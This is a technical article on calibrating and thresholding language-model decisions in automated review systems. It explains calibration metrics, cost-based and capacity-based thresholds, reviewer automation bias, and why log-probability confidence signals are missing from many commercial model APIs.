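# Calibrating language-model decisions when the model gives no usable confidence score

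## What a confidence score is and how it is judged

Many organisations use language models to make routine decisions, such as whether to pay a claim, whether a paper belongs in a literature review, or which department should get a support ticket. For each case, the model picks one of a fixed set of outcomes. A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 attached to a single decision and meant to be the probability that the decision is right. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the decision takes effect at once; otherwise, it goes to a person for review.

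In an invented example, a travel insurer receives 10,000 claims a month, and a language model approves 8,000 of them and declines 2,000. In an audit, senior staff find that 95% of the approvals and 70% of the declines are right, so 9,000 decisions, or 90%, are right. We assume for now that every decision comes with a confidence score and that the insurer sets the threshold at 0.90. 6,000 decisions reach the threshold, and 120 of those are wrong.

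Two figures describe how this arrangement performs. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system acts without review, here 6,000 / 10,000 = 60%. The automated error rate is the share of wrong decisions among those cases, here 120 / 6,000 = 2%. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, call this error rate selective risk and describe a system by its risk–coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) interprets the same rate as the risk of a "silent" failure, a wrong decision that passed the threshold.

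The 120 mistakes are 2% of the automated decisions but 1.2% of all claims, and it is easy to use the wrong denominator. The other 880 mistakes are among the 4,000 claims in the review queue, where 22% of the model's decisions are wrong. Raising the threshold usually lowers the automated error rate and never raises coverage. The best threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost.

### Calibration, ranking and granularity

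Confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often the decisions are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example, in which about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be right. Formally, P(right | score = p) = p for every value p that the score takes. Calibration is a property of a group of decisions. For example, ten decisions scored 0.7 match their outcomes perfectly if seven are right. A single decision is either right or wrong, so, as Lane (2025) notes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, only a score of exactly 0 or 1 could match it.

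Ranking is how well the score places correct decisions above incorrect ones, and it depends only on the order of the scores. Granularity is the number of distinct values the score takes, which determines how many different thresholds are available.

A score can have any one of these properties without the others. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Its score is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish one case from another. If the insurer similarly gave every claim a score of 0.90, any threshold up to 0.90 would automate all 10,000 claims, and any higher threshold would automate none. A score that gives every right decision 0.99 and every wrong one 0.97 orders them perfectly, but the numbers are badly wrong as probabilities. A score can also be well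 calibrated and order cases well but take only three values, which gives the operator only three places to put the threshold. Granularity is not useful alone either, because random scores would give the insurer thousands of possible thresholds, none of which would select claims better than chance.

### The measures, worked on ten decisions

The table shows three scores for ten of the insurer's more difficult claims, eight of which the model decided correctly. Score A always equals the average accuracy. Score B ranks every correct decision above every wrong one but is poorly calibrated, and score C takes three values.

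| Claim | Decision | Right? | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | yes | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 2 | approve | yes | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 3 | decline | yes | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 4 | approve | yes | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 5 | approve | yes | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 6 | decline | yes | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 7 | approve | yes | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 8 | decline | no | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
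| 9 | approve | yes | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 10 | decline | no | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.60 |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts the decisions into groups with similar scores, usually called bins, and averages the gap between score and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n/N) · |a − c|

The sum is over the groups. For each group, n is the number of decisions, a is the share that are correct and c is the mean score. N is the total number of decisions. A plot of a against c is called a reliability diagram, and a calibrated score follows its diagonal. Score C has three groups: four decisions at 0.95, all correct; four at 0.80, three correct; and two at 0.60, one correct. The gaps between a and c are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, so ECE = 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. Score A has an ECE of exactly zero, which shows that a low ECE guarantees little.

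ECE also depends on how the scores are grouped, so an ECE reported without its bins is hard to interpret. If each distinct value of score B forms its own group, the ECE is 0.202. With ten equal bins between 0 and 1, both values fall into the top bin and the ECE drops to 0.186. Binning can also change how scores compare with each other. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared several scores on the same 842 questions. With 15 bins, a score from the model's internal states had an ECE of 0.050, and the confidence the model stated in words had an ECE of 0.037. With 10 bins, the two were nearly equal, at 0.034 and 0.033.

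**The Brier score** needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between each score and the outcome, where y is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and c is now the score of the single decision:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

Lower is better. The Brier score is what statisticians call a proper scoring rule: on average, only the true probabilities minimise it, so a constant score cannot drive it to zero as it can the ECE. With A for the average accuracy, and a, c and n again for the groups, it splits into three parts:

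Brier = Σ (n/N)(c − a)² − Σ (n/N)(a − A)² + A(1 − A)

The first part is calibration error. The second, which is subtracted, is the ranking term, and it grows as the groups' accuracies move away from the average. The third depends only on the base rate, the share of decisions that are right, and not on the score. For score C the sum is 0.004 − 0.035 + 0.160 = 0.129. The split is exact when each distinct value has its own group. With wider bins it is approximate and can mislead. For example, ten equal-width bins would put all of score B's values into one group and cut its ranking term from 0.160 to zero, although the order of the decisions has not changed. Most papers call the ranking term "resolution", a word that others use for granularity.

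**The area under the ROC curve** measures only how well a score ranks right decisions above wrong ones. The curve plots the share of right decisions that pass the threshold against the share of wrong ones that pass, as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the area through a bet that, of one right and one wrong decision drawn at random, the right one has the higher score. The area is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win, so a coin flip would give 0.5. Score C gives 8 × 2 = 16 pairs, of which 11 win, 4 tie and 1 loses, so its area is 13/16, or 0.81.

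| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.202 | 0.060 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.129 |
| Calibration error (added) | 0 | 0.188 | 0.004 |
| Ranking (subtracted) | 0 | 0.160 | 0.035 |
| Base rate (added) | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| ROC area | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Distinct values | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Score B has a worse Brier score than the constant, but the insurer should prefer it because a threshold of 0.98 automates eight claims without error. An insurer that wants 95% accuracy and takes the scores at face value would set the threshold at 0.95, which automates all ten claims and gets two wrong. Labelled decisions, which are past model decisions that a trusted process has marked right or wrong, are enough to correct this because they show how often decisions scored 0.99 or 0.97 are actually right. Rescaling the scores without changing their order can fix calibration but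 not ranking, because it leaves the ROC area unchanged.

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) also found that a score with a lower ECE can be worse at ranking answers. They used 10,705 answers from a small open model, nearly all of them to reading-comprehension questions. A score trained on the model's internal states had an ECE of 0.22, while a decision model, built to return a probability without generating any text, had an ECE of 0.07. But the decision model's ROC area was 0.74, compared with 0.88 for the internal-state score. When the automated answers had to be 95% right, the decision model covered 0.2% of the cases and the internal-state score covered 62%. Rescaling then lowered the internal-state score's ECE to 0.006.

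Scores with the same ROC area can cover different shares of cases at a strict accuracy target. The area averages over all thresholds, while coverage at a strict target depends on the few wrong decisions with very high scores. In the same experiment, three scores each had an area of 0.80 but covered 9%, 18% and 23% of cases at the 95% target. Coverage at the required automated error rate matters most to an operator, and the other measures help to explain it.

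Granularity has to be measured separately, and *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) does this by counting a score's distinct values after rounding to four decimals. Cases with the same score pass or fail together, so a score with three values allows at most three combinations of coverage and automated error rate. For score C, these are 40% coverage with no errors, 80% coverage with a 12.5% error rate, and 100% coverage with a 20% error rate. An insurer that tolerates a 5% error rate can automate only 40% of cases, even if its reviewers cannot handle the other 60%. Rescaling does not help, because it changes the three values without adding more. A score can have many distinct values and still give nearly every case the same one, so the paper also measures how evenly the cases spread over the range.

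### Confidence in the answer and the probability of "yes"

When there are two possible outcomes, "confidence" can mean two different numbers. One is the model's confidence in the answer it chose. The other is the probability of the "yes" class, which standard evaluation software often takes as input. If "approve" is the yes class and the model approves with confidence c, the yes probability s is c. If it declines with confidence c, s is 1 − c. A decline at 0.95 is therefore a yes probability of 0.05, and software that receives 0.95 instead will treat a confident decline as a confident approval. Sun and colleagues think this mix-up is partly why the confidence figures that models state have a bad reputation.

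The number to compare with the threshold is the larger of s and 1 − s. Using the yes probability s itself would send every confident decline to a reviewer. The larger value is 0.95 for the decline at 0.95 and 0.55 for a hesitant approval at 0.55. Granularity is also measured on this number, so yes probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 count as one value because both become 0.9.

Occasionally a model declines with a confidence below 0.5. If the confidence is 0.40, for example, the conversion gives "approve" a probability of 0.60, which contradicts the decision. Sun and colleagues found confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 3% of their cases, and a cautious system would send these to a person. The conversion does not apply when there are more than two outcomes, because the remaining probability is spread over several alternatives. In that case, the score is the probability of the chosen outcome.

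Taking the larger of the two numbers treats approvals and declines alike, which can hide serious miscalibration within each group. The insurer's constant score of 0.90 is perfectly calibrated over all claims, yet approvals are right 95% of the time and declines only 70%. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) gives a more extreme example, in which a score of 0.6 is correct on average, but predictions of one class are right 20% of the time and predictions of the other are always right. The paper also reports a milder version in a real image classifier. Among its predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy matched the scores, but predictions of one class were right about 20% of the time and those of another about 90%.

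Their remedy is to require calibration separately for each decision, so that, for example, 90% of the declines scored 0.9 are right. In a two-outcome system, this amounts to requiring that the yes probability itself be calibrated. The insurer's constant fails this test because it implies that 10% of the declined claims deserved payment, when the true figure is 30%. Errors can also cancel between kinds of case, such as lost luggage and medical bills, so one reliability diagram for the whole system is not enough.

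### Where confidence signals come from

A confidence signal is anything the model or its service returns that could indicate how likely a decision is to be right. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts methods by the access they need. White-box methods need the model's internals, grey-box methods need some signals beyond the text, and black-box methods need only the text.

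| Signal | What it is | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states | The numbers inside the network as it processes a case, which a small trained classifier turns into a score | White-box: the model itself, usually on the operator's own machines |
| Log-probabilities | The logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) it produced | Grey-box: a service that returns them with the text |
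| Stated confidence | A figure that the model writes in its answer because the prompt asks for one | Black-box: the text of one answer |
| Agreement | How often repeated or reworded requests lead to the same decision | Black-box: the text of several answers |

Many widely used models are available only through services that hide the first two signals (Wang and Zhang, 2026, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*). *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides the methods for these models into two main families, those that compare answers and those that ask the model to assess itself. A second model that reads the case and the decision can also supply a confidence score.

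None of these signals starts out as a probability of being right. A log-probability describes the choice of a token, and agreement describes how stable an answer is, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time. An operator needs labelled decisions to tell whether a signal can serve as a confidence score. The measures above require only the score for each decision and whether it was right, but the operator will generally have to collect this data itself. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

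## Setting the threshold: costs, accuracy targets and reviewer capacity

An operator can set a threshold based on the costs of errors and reviews, the accuracy required of automated decisions, or the number of cases reviewers can handle. Each approach places different requirements on the score.

| Rule | Where the threshold goes | What the score must offer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Where acting on a case costs as much as reviewing it | Calibrated probabilities |
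| Accuracy target | At the lowest score that keeps the automated error rate within the target | Ranking, if the operator has labelled decisions; calibration as well, if not |
| Capacity | Just above the N lowest-scored cases, where N is the number that reviewers can handle | Ranking, and enough granularity to cut the queue near N |

Calibration is not always necessary. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that the best policy is to accept the cases with the lowest expected loss and reject the rest, and that only the cut-off depends on whether the operator starts from costs, an accuracy target or reviewer capacity. A score that ranks cases correctly is therefore enough if the operator finds the cut-off from data, but calibration matters if the operator reads the score as a probability.

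### The cost rule

The cost rule comes from research on pattern recognition, where a classifier with a "reject option" may decline to answer at a fixed cost. It should decline whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds that cost. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) analyses the resulting trade-off between errors and rejections.

In a decision system, a rejected case goes to a person, who costs money and can also be wrong. Let p be the probability that the model's decision is right, E the cost of an error, R the cost of a review and m the chance that a reviewed case still ends wrong. Acting on the decision has an expected cost of (1 − p)E, and reviewing it costs R + mE. The system should therefore act without review when

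(1 − p)E < R + mE, or equivalently p > 1 − m − R/E.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives the same condition for figures that software extracts from invoices and bank statements.

A hypothetical company uses a language model to decide whether to pay or refuse 10,000 supplier invoices a week, and 8% of the model's decisions are wrong. An error costs $200 on average, a review costs $6, and 2% of reviewed cases still end in the wrong decision. The threshold is therefore 1 − 0.02 − 6/200 = 0.95.

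If the company acts on every decision, its 800 errors cost $160,000 a week. If it reviews all 10,000 cases, each case costs $6 for the review and $4 for the errors that remain, so the total is $100,000. If a score isolates 6,000 cases with an error rate of only 1%, the company can act on those at a cost of 60 × $200 = $12,000 and review the other 4,000 for $40,000. The total falls to $52,000, although neither the model nor the reviewers have improved.

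The threshold is quite sensitive to the cost of an error. It rises to 0.977 at $2,000 per error and drops to 0.68 at $20. If an error costs less than about $6.12, a review never pays for itself, however doubtful the case. However costly an error is, the threshold never exceeds m (0.98), because above that point the model is more reliable than the reviewer.

### What miscalibration costs

Suppose that 1,000 of the invoices have a score of 0.97 but the model is right on only 90% of them. If the score were accurate, the expected cost of acting on one of these invoices would be 0.03 × $200 = $6, which is less than the $10 for a review, so the system acts. The actual expected cost is 0.10 × $200 = $20, so the company loses $10 more per invoice on average than if it had reviewed them, or $10,000 a week.

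Scores that are too low also cost money, though less in this example. A case scored 0.90 that is actually 98% likely to be right goes to a reviewer for $10, when acting on it would have cost $4 on average. But a case scored 0.99 with a true probability of 0.96 costs nothing extra, because both numbers are above 0.95 and the system acts either way. For a fixed threshold, only errors that move a case across it matter. An average over the whole range, such as the ECE, can obscure a costly error near the threshold or include a harmless one far from it.

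The company can avoid this problem by using labelled decisions to find the score above which individual decisions are right at least 95% of the time. It can then set the threshold there, even if that score is 0.985. This amounts to calibrating the score only at the threshold, where calibration matters.

Filcik (2026), in *From extraction to action*, a post on Microsoft's developer blog, reports that a large insurer cut its human review burden in document processing by nearly 50% compared with its earlier systems. Filcik attributes this to understanding what the scores meant and calibrating on representative documents, not to a single "magic" threshold. This is a vendor's account of its own product. A smaller review burden is also a gain only if the automated error rate stays acceptable.

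### Accuracy targets

Many organisations cannot price an error but can say how many they will tolerate. With labelled decisions, the procedure is simple. The operator sorts them from the highest score to the lowest, tracks the share of wrong decisions on the way down, and takes the lowest score at which that share is still within the target. Only the order matters. If every score were half as large, the threshold would be half as large too, and the same cases would pass. (A threshold from a finite sample can still miss its target on new cases, and statistical methods exist to bound that risk.)

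Without labelled decisions, the operator has to estimate the automated error rate from the scores, by averaging 1 − score over the cases that pass the threshold. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the scores are calibrated.

A stricter accuracy target can greatly reduce the share of cases that are automated. In Alves and Vermeersch's experiment, the best score covered 85.5% of cases at a 90% target, 62% at 95% and only 38% at 97%. They suggest choosing the target by how hard an error is to undo, with a stricter one for patient records than for support tickets. Changing the target may have no effect if the score is too coarse. Another of their scores took only 13 distinct values and automated the same 0.5% of answers at all three targets.

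An accuracy target applies to the average automated case, whereas the cost rule applies to each case separately, so automating more cases can meet the target and still raise costs. If the invoice company adds the 1,000 cases that the model gets right 90% of the time to its 6,000 good ones, 160 of 7,000 automated decisions are wrong, or 2.3%, which is within a 5% target. But the weekly cost rises from $52,000 to $62,000, because each added case costs an average of $20 in errors instead of $10 for review. An operator who knows the costs, even roughly, should check a target against them.

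Systems that grade students' short answers automatically set their thresholds in different ways. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier examples. Funayama and colleagues use an accuracy target, setting the threshold on a development dataset to limit grading errors. Zehner and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises Youden's index. Applied to right and wrong decisions, the index is the share of right decisions that pass the threshold minus the share of wrong decisions that pass. With a calibrated score, it peaks when the threshold equals the overall accuracy. For the invoice company that would be 0.92, whatever errors and reviews cost.

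### Reviewer capacity

Sometimes the number of reviewers is fixed and the operator can only decide which cases they see. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) studies this version of the reject option, in which the limit is how fast people can process rejected cases, and traces it to a 1957 paper by Chow. If the invoice company has time for 4,000 reviews a week, it sends the 4,000 lowest-scored cases to its reviewers. It can do this without probabilities or labelled decisions, but it needs labelled decisions to find out how many errors get through.

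Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested a capacity rule on physics marking in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. Several language models marked each answer, and the spread of their marks served as the measure of doubt. On 1,151 questions from school exams and textbooks, the 20% of answers with the widest spread contained 59% of the total marking error, and the top 5% contained 19%. If people marked that 20%, the average error on the remaining answers would be 6.5% of the available marks, compared with 12.7% across all answers.

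The same rule failed on other tasks. Choosing cases by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random for scientific plots, and did worse for essays. Yeadon and colleagues explain that disagreement means at least one model is wrong when a question has a single correct answer, but not when the judgement is graded or holistic. A capacity rule always fills the queue, so a poor ranking can go unnoticed unless someone audits the automated cases.

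Cong and colleagues had more success with a score that combined several confidence signals with a measure of how ambiguous similar answers had been. When they set aside the 40% of short answers with the lowest confidence, accuracy on the rest rose from 70% to about 90%.

With a coarse score, there may be no threshold that exactly fills the review queue. Suppose the invoice company's score takes three values, with 1,500 cases at 0.80, 3,500 at 0.90 and 5,000 at 0.95. A threshold can send 1,500 or 5,000 cases to review, but not 4,000. The company can reach 4,000 by drawing 2,500 of the 3,500 tied cases at random, and the optimal policy that Franc and colleagues derive also randomises at the cut-off. But within the tied group, the draw is no better than chance at finding errors.

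Capacity also varies from day to day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a queue in which every waiting case has a cost. The cost of sending one more case to review is then the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the delay it causes. The best threshold therefore depends on the backlog. If congestion added $4 to the cost of each review at the invoice company, its threshold would fall from 0.95 to 0.93 until the queue cleared.

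An operator can also combine the rules. Lonkar's version minimises the total cost of errors and reviews, with limits on critical errors and on the share of cases that go to review. If no threshold meets all the limits, the system does not qualify for automatic processing. Lonkar warns against relaxing the threshold after seeing the test errors.

### When errors have different costs

The $200 is an average. Suppose that paying an invoice wrongly costs $350, because the money is hard to recover, and refusing one wrongly costs $50. Let s be the probability that the invoice should be paid, and let reviewers err on 2% of cases of either kind. The expected costs are:

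- pay without review: (1 − s) × $350
- refuse without review: s × $50
- review: $6 + 0.02 × [(1 − s) × $350 + s × $50]

Paying is cheapest when s is above 0.98, and refusing is cheapest when s is below about 0.23. Cases in between go to a reviewer. The threshold for confidence in the chosen answer is therefore 0.98 for payments and about 0.77 for refusals, so a single threshold of 0.95 would be wrong for both. *MOBA* (2019) covers a family of such rules with two rejection thresholds. These rules need a score calibrated separately for payments and refusals.

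Setting a separate threshold for each class can help even when the costs are equal. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes class-specific thresholds instead.

The same error can also matter more in some cases than in others. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), AI and human totals for handwritten university exams had a correlation of 0.97 and differed by about two-thirds of a mark on average. Such a difference doesn't affect most students' grades, but it can change the grade of a student near a boundary. The paper therefore recommends the system as an aid to instructors, not as a replacement for them in borderline cases.

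When errors differ in cost, a capacity rule needs more than a ranking by confidence. Reviewers should first see the cases where review saves the most money, which depends on both the probability of an error and its cost. An invoice with a 1% chance of a $2,000 error has an expected loss of $20, twice that of an invoice with a 10% chance of a $100 error. Ranking by confidence alone would send the second invoice to review first.

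### Reviewers who follow the model

A single value of m suits a reviewer who decides without seeing the model's answer, but even then m is not zero. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh, 2026) found that two human graders of the same computer-vision exam differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35, while the best model configuration had an average error of 1.64.

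Most reviewers do see the model's answer, and then m depends on whether that answer is right. Lonkar recommends measuring how often reviewers accept a wrong output (a) and how often they change a right one (b). The chance that a reviewed case ends wrong is then (1 − p)a + pb. This matters because a good score concentrates errors in the queue. With Alves and Vermeersch's best score at the 95% target, 43% of the answers in the queue were wrong, compared with 19% overall. The invoice company's queue of 4,000 contains 740 wrong decisions. For only 2% of the queue to end wrong, reviewers must correct 89% of the wrong decisions and change none of the right ones.

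That may be optimistic. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. The workers caught 82% of the mistyped digits and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required applying the reporting rules. The experiment had no comparison group without AI suggestions, so it does not show how many of these misses the suggestions caused.

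If the invoice company's reviewers caught 82% of the errors in the queue, the weekly total would be about $63,000 instead of $52,000. At 31%, it would be about $138,000, not far below the cost of having no reviewers. Assuming that reviewers never change a correct decision to a wrong one, the threshold is 1 − R/[E(1 − a)], which is 0.96 when they catch 82% of errors and 0.90 when they catch 31%. The second threshold is lower because reviews that catch fewer errors are worth paying for only in more doubtful cases.

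Other experiments do isolate the effect of wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The effect was smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathology experts gave up a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and corrected a mistaken one after good advice in 29. Time pressure made the resulting errors worse but not more frequent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of this "automation bias" appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

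Review design can reduce the problem. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on an AI when they must decide before seeing its recommendation. Deciding first probably makes each review slower, so the operator accepts a higher R in return for a lower m. Beck and colleagues found that people flagged fewer errors when they also had to supply the correct figure, and they suggest giving the two jobs to different people. Bonus payments had no consistent effect.

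An operator can measure a and b directly by mixing cases with known answers into the queue. Without a check like this, the operator can only guess the value of m in the cost rule.

### Learning to defer

Reviewers are also better at some cases than others, so two cases with the same score can call for different decisions. Suppose two invoices both have a score of 0.90, so acting on either costs $20 in expectation. One is a faded, handwritten page on which reviewers err 8% of the time, so reviewing it costs $6 + $16 = $22. The other is a clean printout on which they err 1% of the time, so reviewing it costs $6 + $2 = $8. The company should act on the first without review and send the second to a reviewer.

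Learning to defer trains a system to make this comparison. Saketos and colleagues credit the founding work to Madras and colleagues (2018) and to Mozannar and Sontag (2020). These early methods train the predictor and the deferral rule together, so the predictor can concentrate on cases that people find hard. An organisation that rents a language model usually cannot retrain it this way, but later methods leave the model fixed and learn only when to defer. For both approaches, the operator needs past cases for which it knows both the reviewer's decision and the right answer, and these are harder to collect than ordinary labelled decisions.

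Saketos and colleagues instead try to learn the rule during operation, starting without a labelled set. Only reviewed cases produce labels, so if the system overestimates its accuracy at some confidence level early on, it stops sending those cases to review and never gets the labels that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of its accuracy at each level, which rises as reviews accumulate. They tested it on mathematics and medical questions and found that taking the review queue into account helped when reviewers could not keep up.

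Their model assumes that the expert is always right. If reviewers tend to follow the language model, each wrong decision they accept would be recorded as correct, and the system would learn to rely on the language model's decisions in the cases where reviewers miss its errors.

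## How the score comes to be missing, and what then goes wrong

All the rules above require a score for each case. Log-probabilities are the easiest source because they come with the answer, without a second request. But many leading commercial models no longer return them, or never did.

### Which services return log-probabilities

For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues surveyed OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers, in December 2025. They sent a one-letter prompt to all 813 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider), and 710 replied. They then repeated the request and asked for log-probabilities, which 164 of the 710 (23%) returned. The survey counts endpoints, not traffic, so the share of real decisions that come with log-probabilities could be quite different.

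The table shows how access stood in late 2026 for the main model families.

| Models | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | No |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Only with reasoning turned off |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Not with reasoning on; sources disagree about reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No, because reasoning is always on |
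| Claude (all models) | No |
| Gemini 2.5 | Yes, with interruptions |
| Gemini 3 series | No, although early previews returned them |
| xAI's models | Yes, as of the 2025 survey |
| Open-weight models (Qwen, Llama, Mistral and others) | Depends on the provider; yes if the operator runs the model itself |

OpenAI restricts access to log-probabilities according to a model's reasoning setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept log-probability requests only when reasoning effort is "none", and the original GPT-5 models reject them altogether. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* keeps the rule, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so they cannot provide log-probabilities. AI SDK's *OpenAI*, a manual page for a software library that calls models, is stricter and lists log-probabilities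 as unsupported on every model from GPT-6 onwards. Operators should therefore test the exact combination of model, settings and library they plan to use.

Some newer models still return log-probabilities, but for fewer tokens. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return them for up to 20 alternative tokens at each position, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and that Claude has never returned any.

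*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025, but sources from 2026 disagree about whether newer models still return them. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) lists them as available for Gemini 2.0 and later, whereas Hsiao reports that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Posts on Google's developer forum probably explain the difference. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user describes preview versions that returned log-probabilities until the same requests began to fail. J_Kvt later asked about Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*. A reply, apparently from Google staff, confirmed that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intentional.

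Chauvin and colleagues cite research showing that log-probabilities can reveal the text of a prompt and proprietary details of a model's design, so providers have reasons to be careful about sharing them.

### Why log-probabilities can mislead after reasoning

Suppose the travel insurer asks its model to reason about a claim before deciding. The model writes that the policy excludes trips cancelled for work, that the traveller cancelled for work, and that the claim therefore fails. After that text, "decline" is almost the only word that fits, so its probability might be 0.99. The probability would be just as high if the model had misread the policy, because it measures only how well the decision follows from the reasoning.

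In symbols, the model's overall probability of giving a decision is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

P(decision | case) = Σ P(reasoning | case) × P(decision | case, reasoning)

The log-probability of the final token gives only the last factor, for the one passage that the model happened to write. Suppose that 70% of the possible passages lead to "approve" and 30% to "decline", and that each makes its conclusion 99% certain. The overall probability of "approve" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.70, but every single reply carries a figure of about 0.99. (Even 0.70 is only the probability that the model says "approve", not that approving is right.)

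Turning reasoning off does not necessarily solve the problem. OpenAI suggests in its GPT-5.4 guide that developers who do so should prompt the model to "think" or outline its steps before answering. The log-probabilities are then available, but the decision token again comes after a written argument. The insurer could ask for the decision first and the explanation second, but the model would decide without working through the claim, which may reduce accuracy on difficult claims.

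The score also depends on which tokens the operator reads. Suppose a reply has ten tokens. Nine are brackets, labels and quotation marks, each with a probability of almost 1, and the tenth is the decision, with a probability of 0.60. Averaging the ten log-probabilities and converting back gives 0.60^(1/10) ≈ 0.95, so the claim passes the insurer's threshold of 0.90 because the predictable formatting tokens raised the average.

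Log-probabilities also vary slightly between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly over two weeks and received values that fluctuated around an average. A case close to the threshold could therefore pass on one request and fail on the next.

### Four kinds of absence

**The service offers no signal.** This is the easiest case to notice, especially when a request for log-probabilities returns an error. It often follows an upgrade. *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a team that used log-probabilities to judge answers drawn from documents and had to stop when it moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini.

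Sometimes the score is missing but no error appears. Anthropic lets developers call Claude through OpenAI's client software. The Chinese edition of its guide to this, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability field in the response as always empty. An older edition lists the request for log-probabilities as ignored. A program written for GPT-4o could therefore keep running after a switch to Claude, but without its confidence signal.

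Requiring the model to reply in a fixed data format is one way to lose the confidence score. *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a January 2026 forum post, describes a developer who wanted log-probabilities as a confidence signal for classification labels. GPT-5.1 returned them for an ordinary reply but returned an empty list when the developer required a fixed format. GPT-4.1 still returned them in that format. This is a problem because a fixed format is also the usual way to make decisions easy for software to read.

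Software between the operator and the model can also remove the request for log-probabilities. AI SDK deletes the log-probability setting for GPT-6 models and returns a warning, which a program may never record. According to *Drop Unsupported Params*, LiteLLM raises an error by default but has an option to drop unsupported settings. OpenRouter does not, by default, restrict a request to providers that support every setting in it, so log-probabilities could be returned for some requests and not others as it switches providers. An older cause was a daily quota. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a Gemini user reports reaching the daily limit on requests with log-probabilities after three calls.

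**The signal is present but constant.** The insurer's score of 0.90 for every claim was an example. Stated confidence can also be nearly constant when a model uses only a few figures. A check for empty fields misses this problem, but checking how many distinct values the score takes reveals it.

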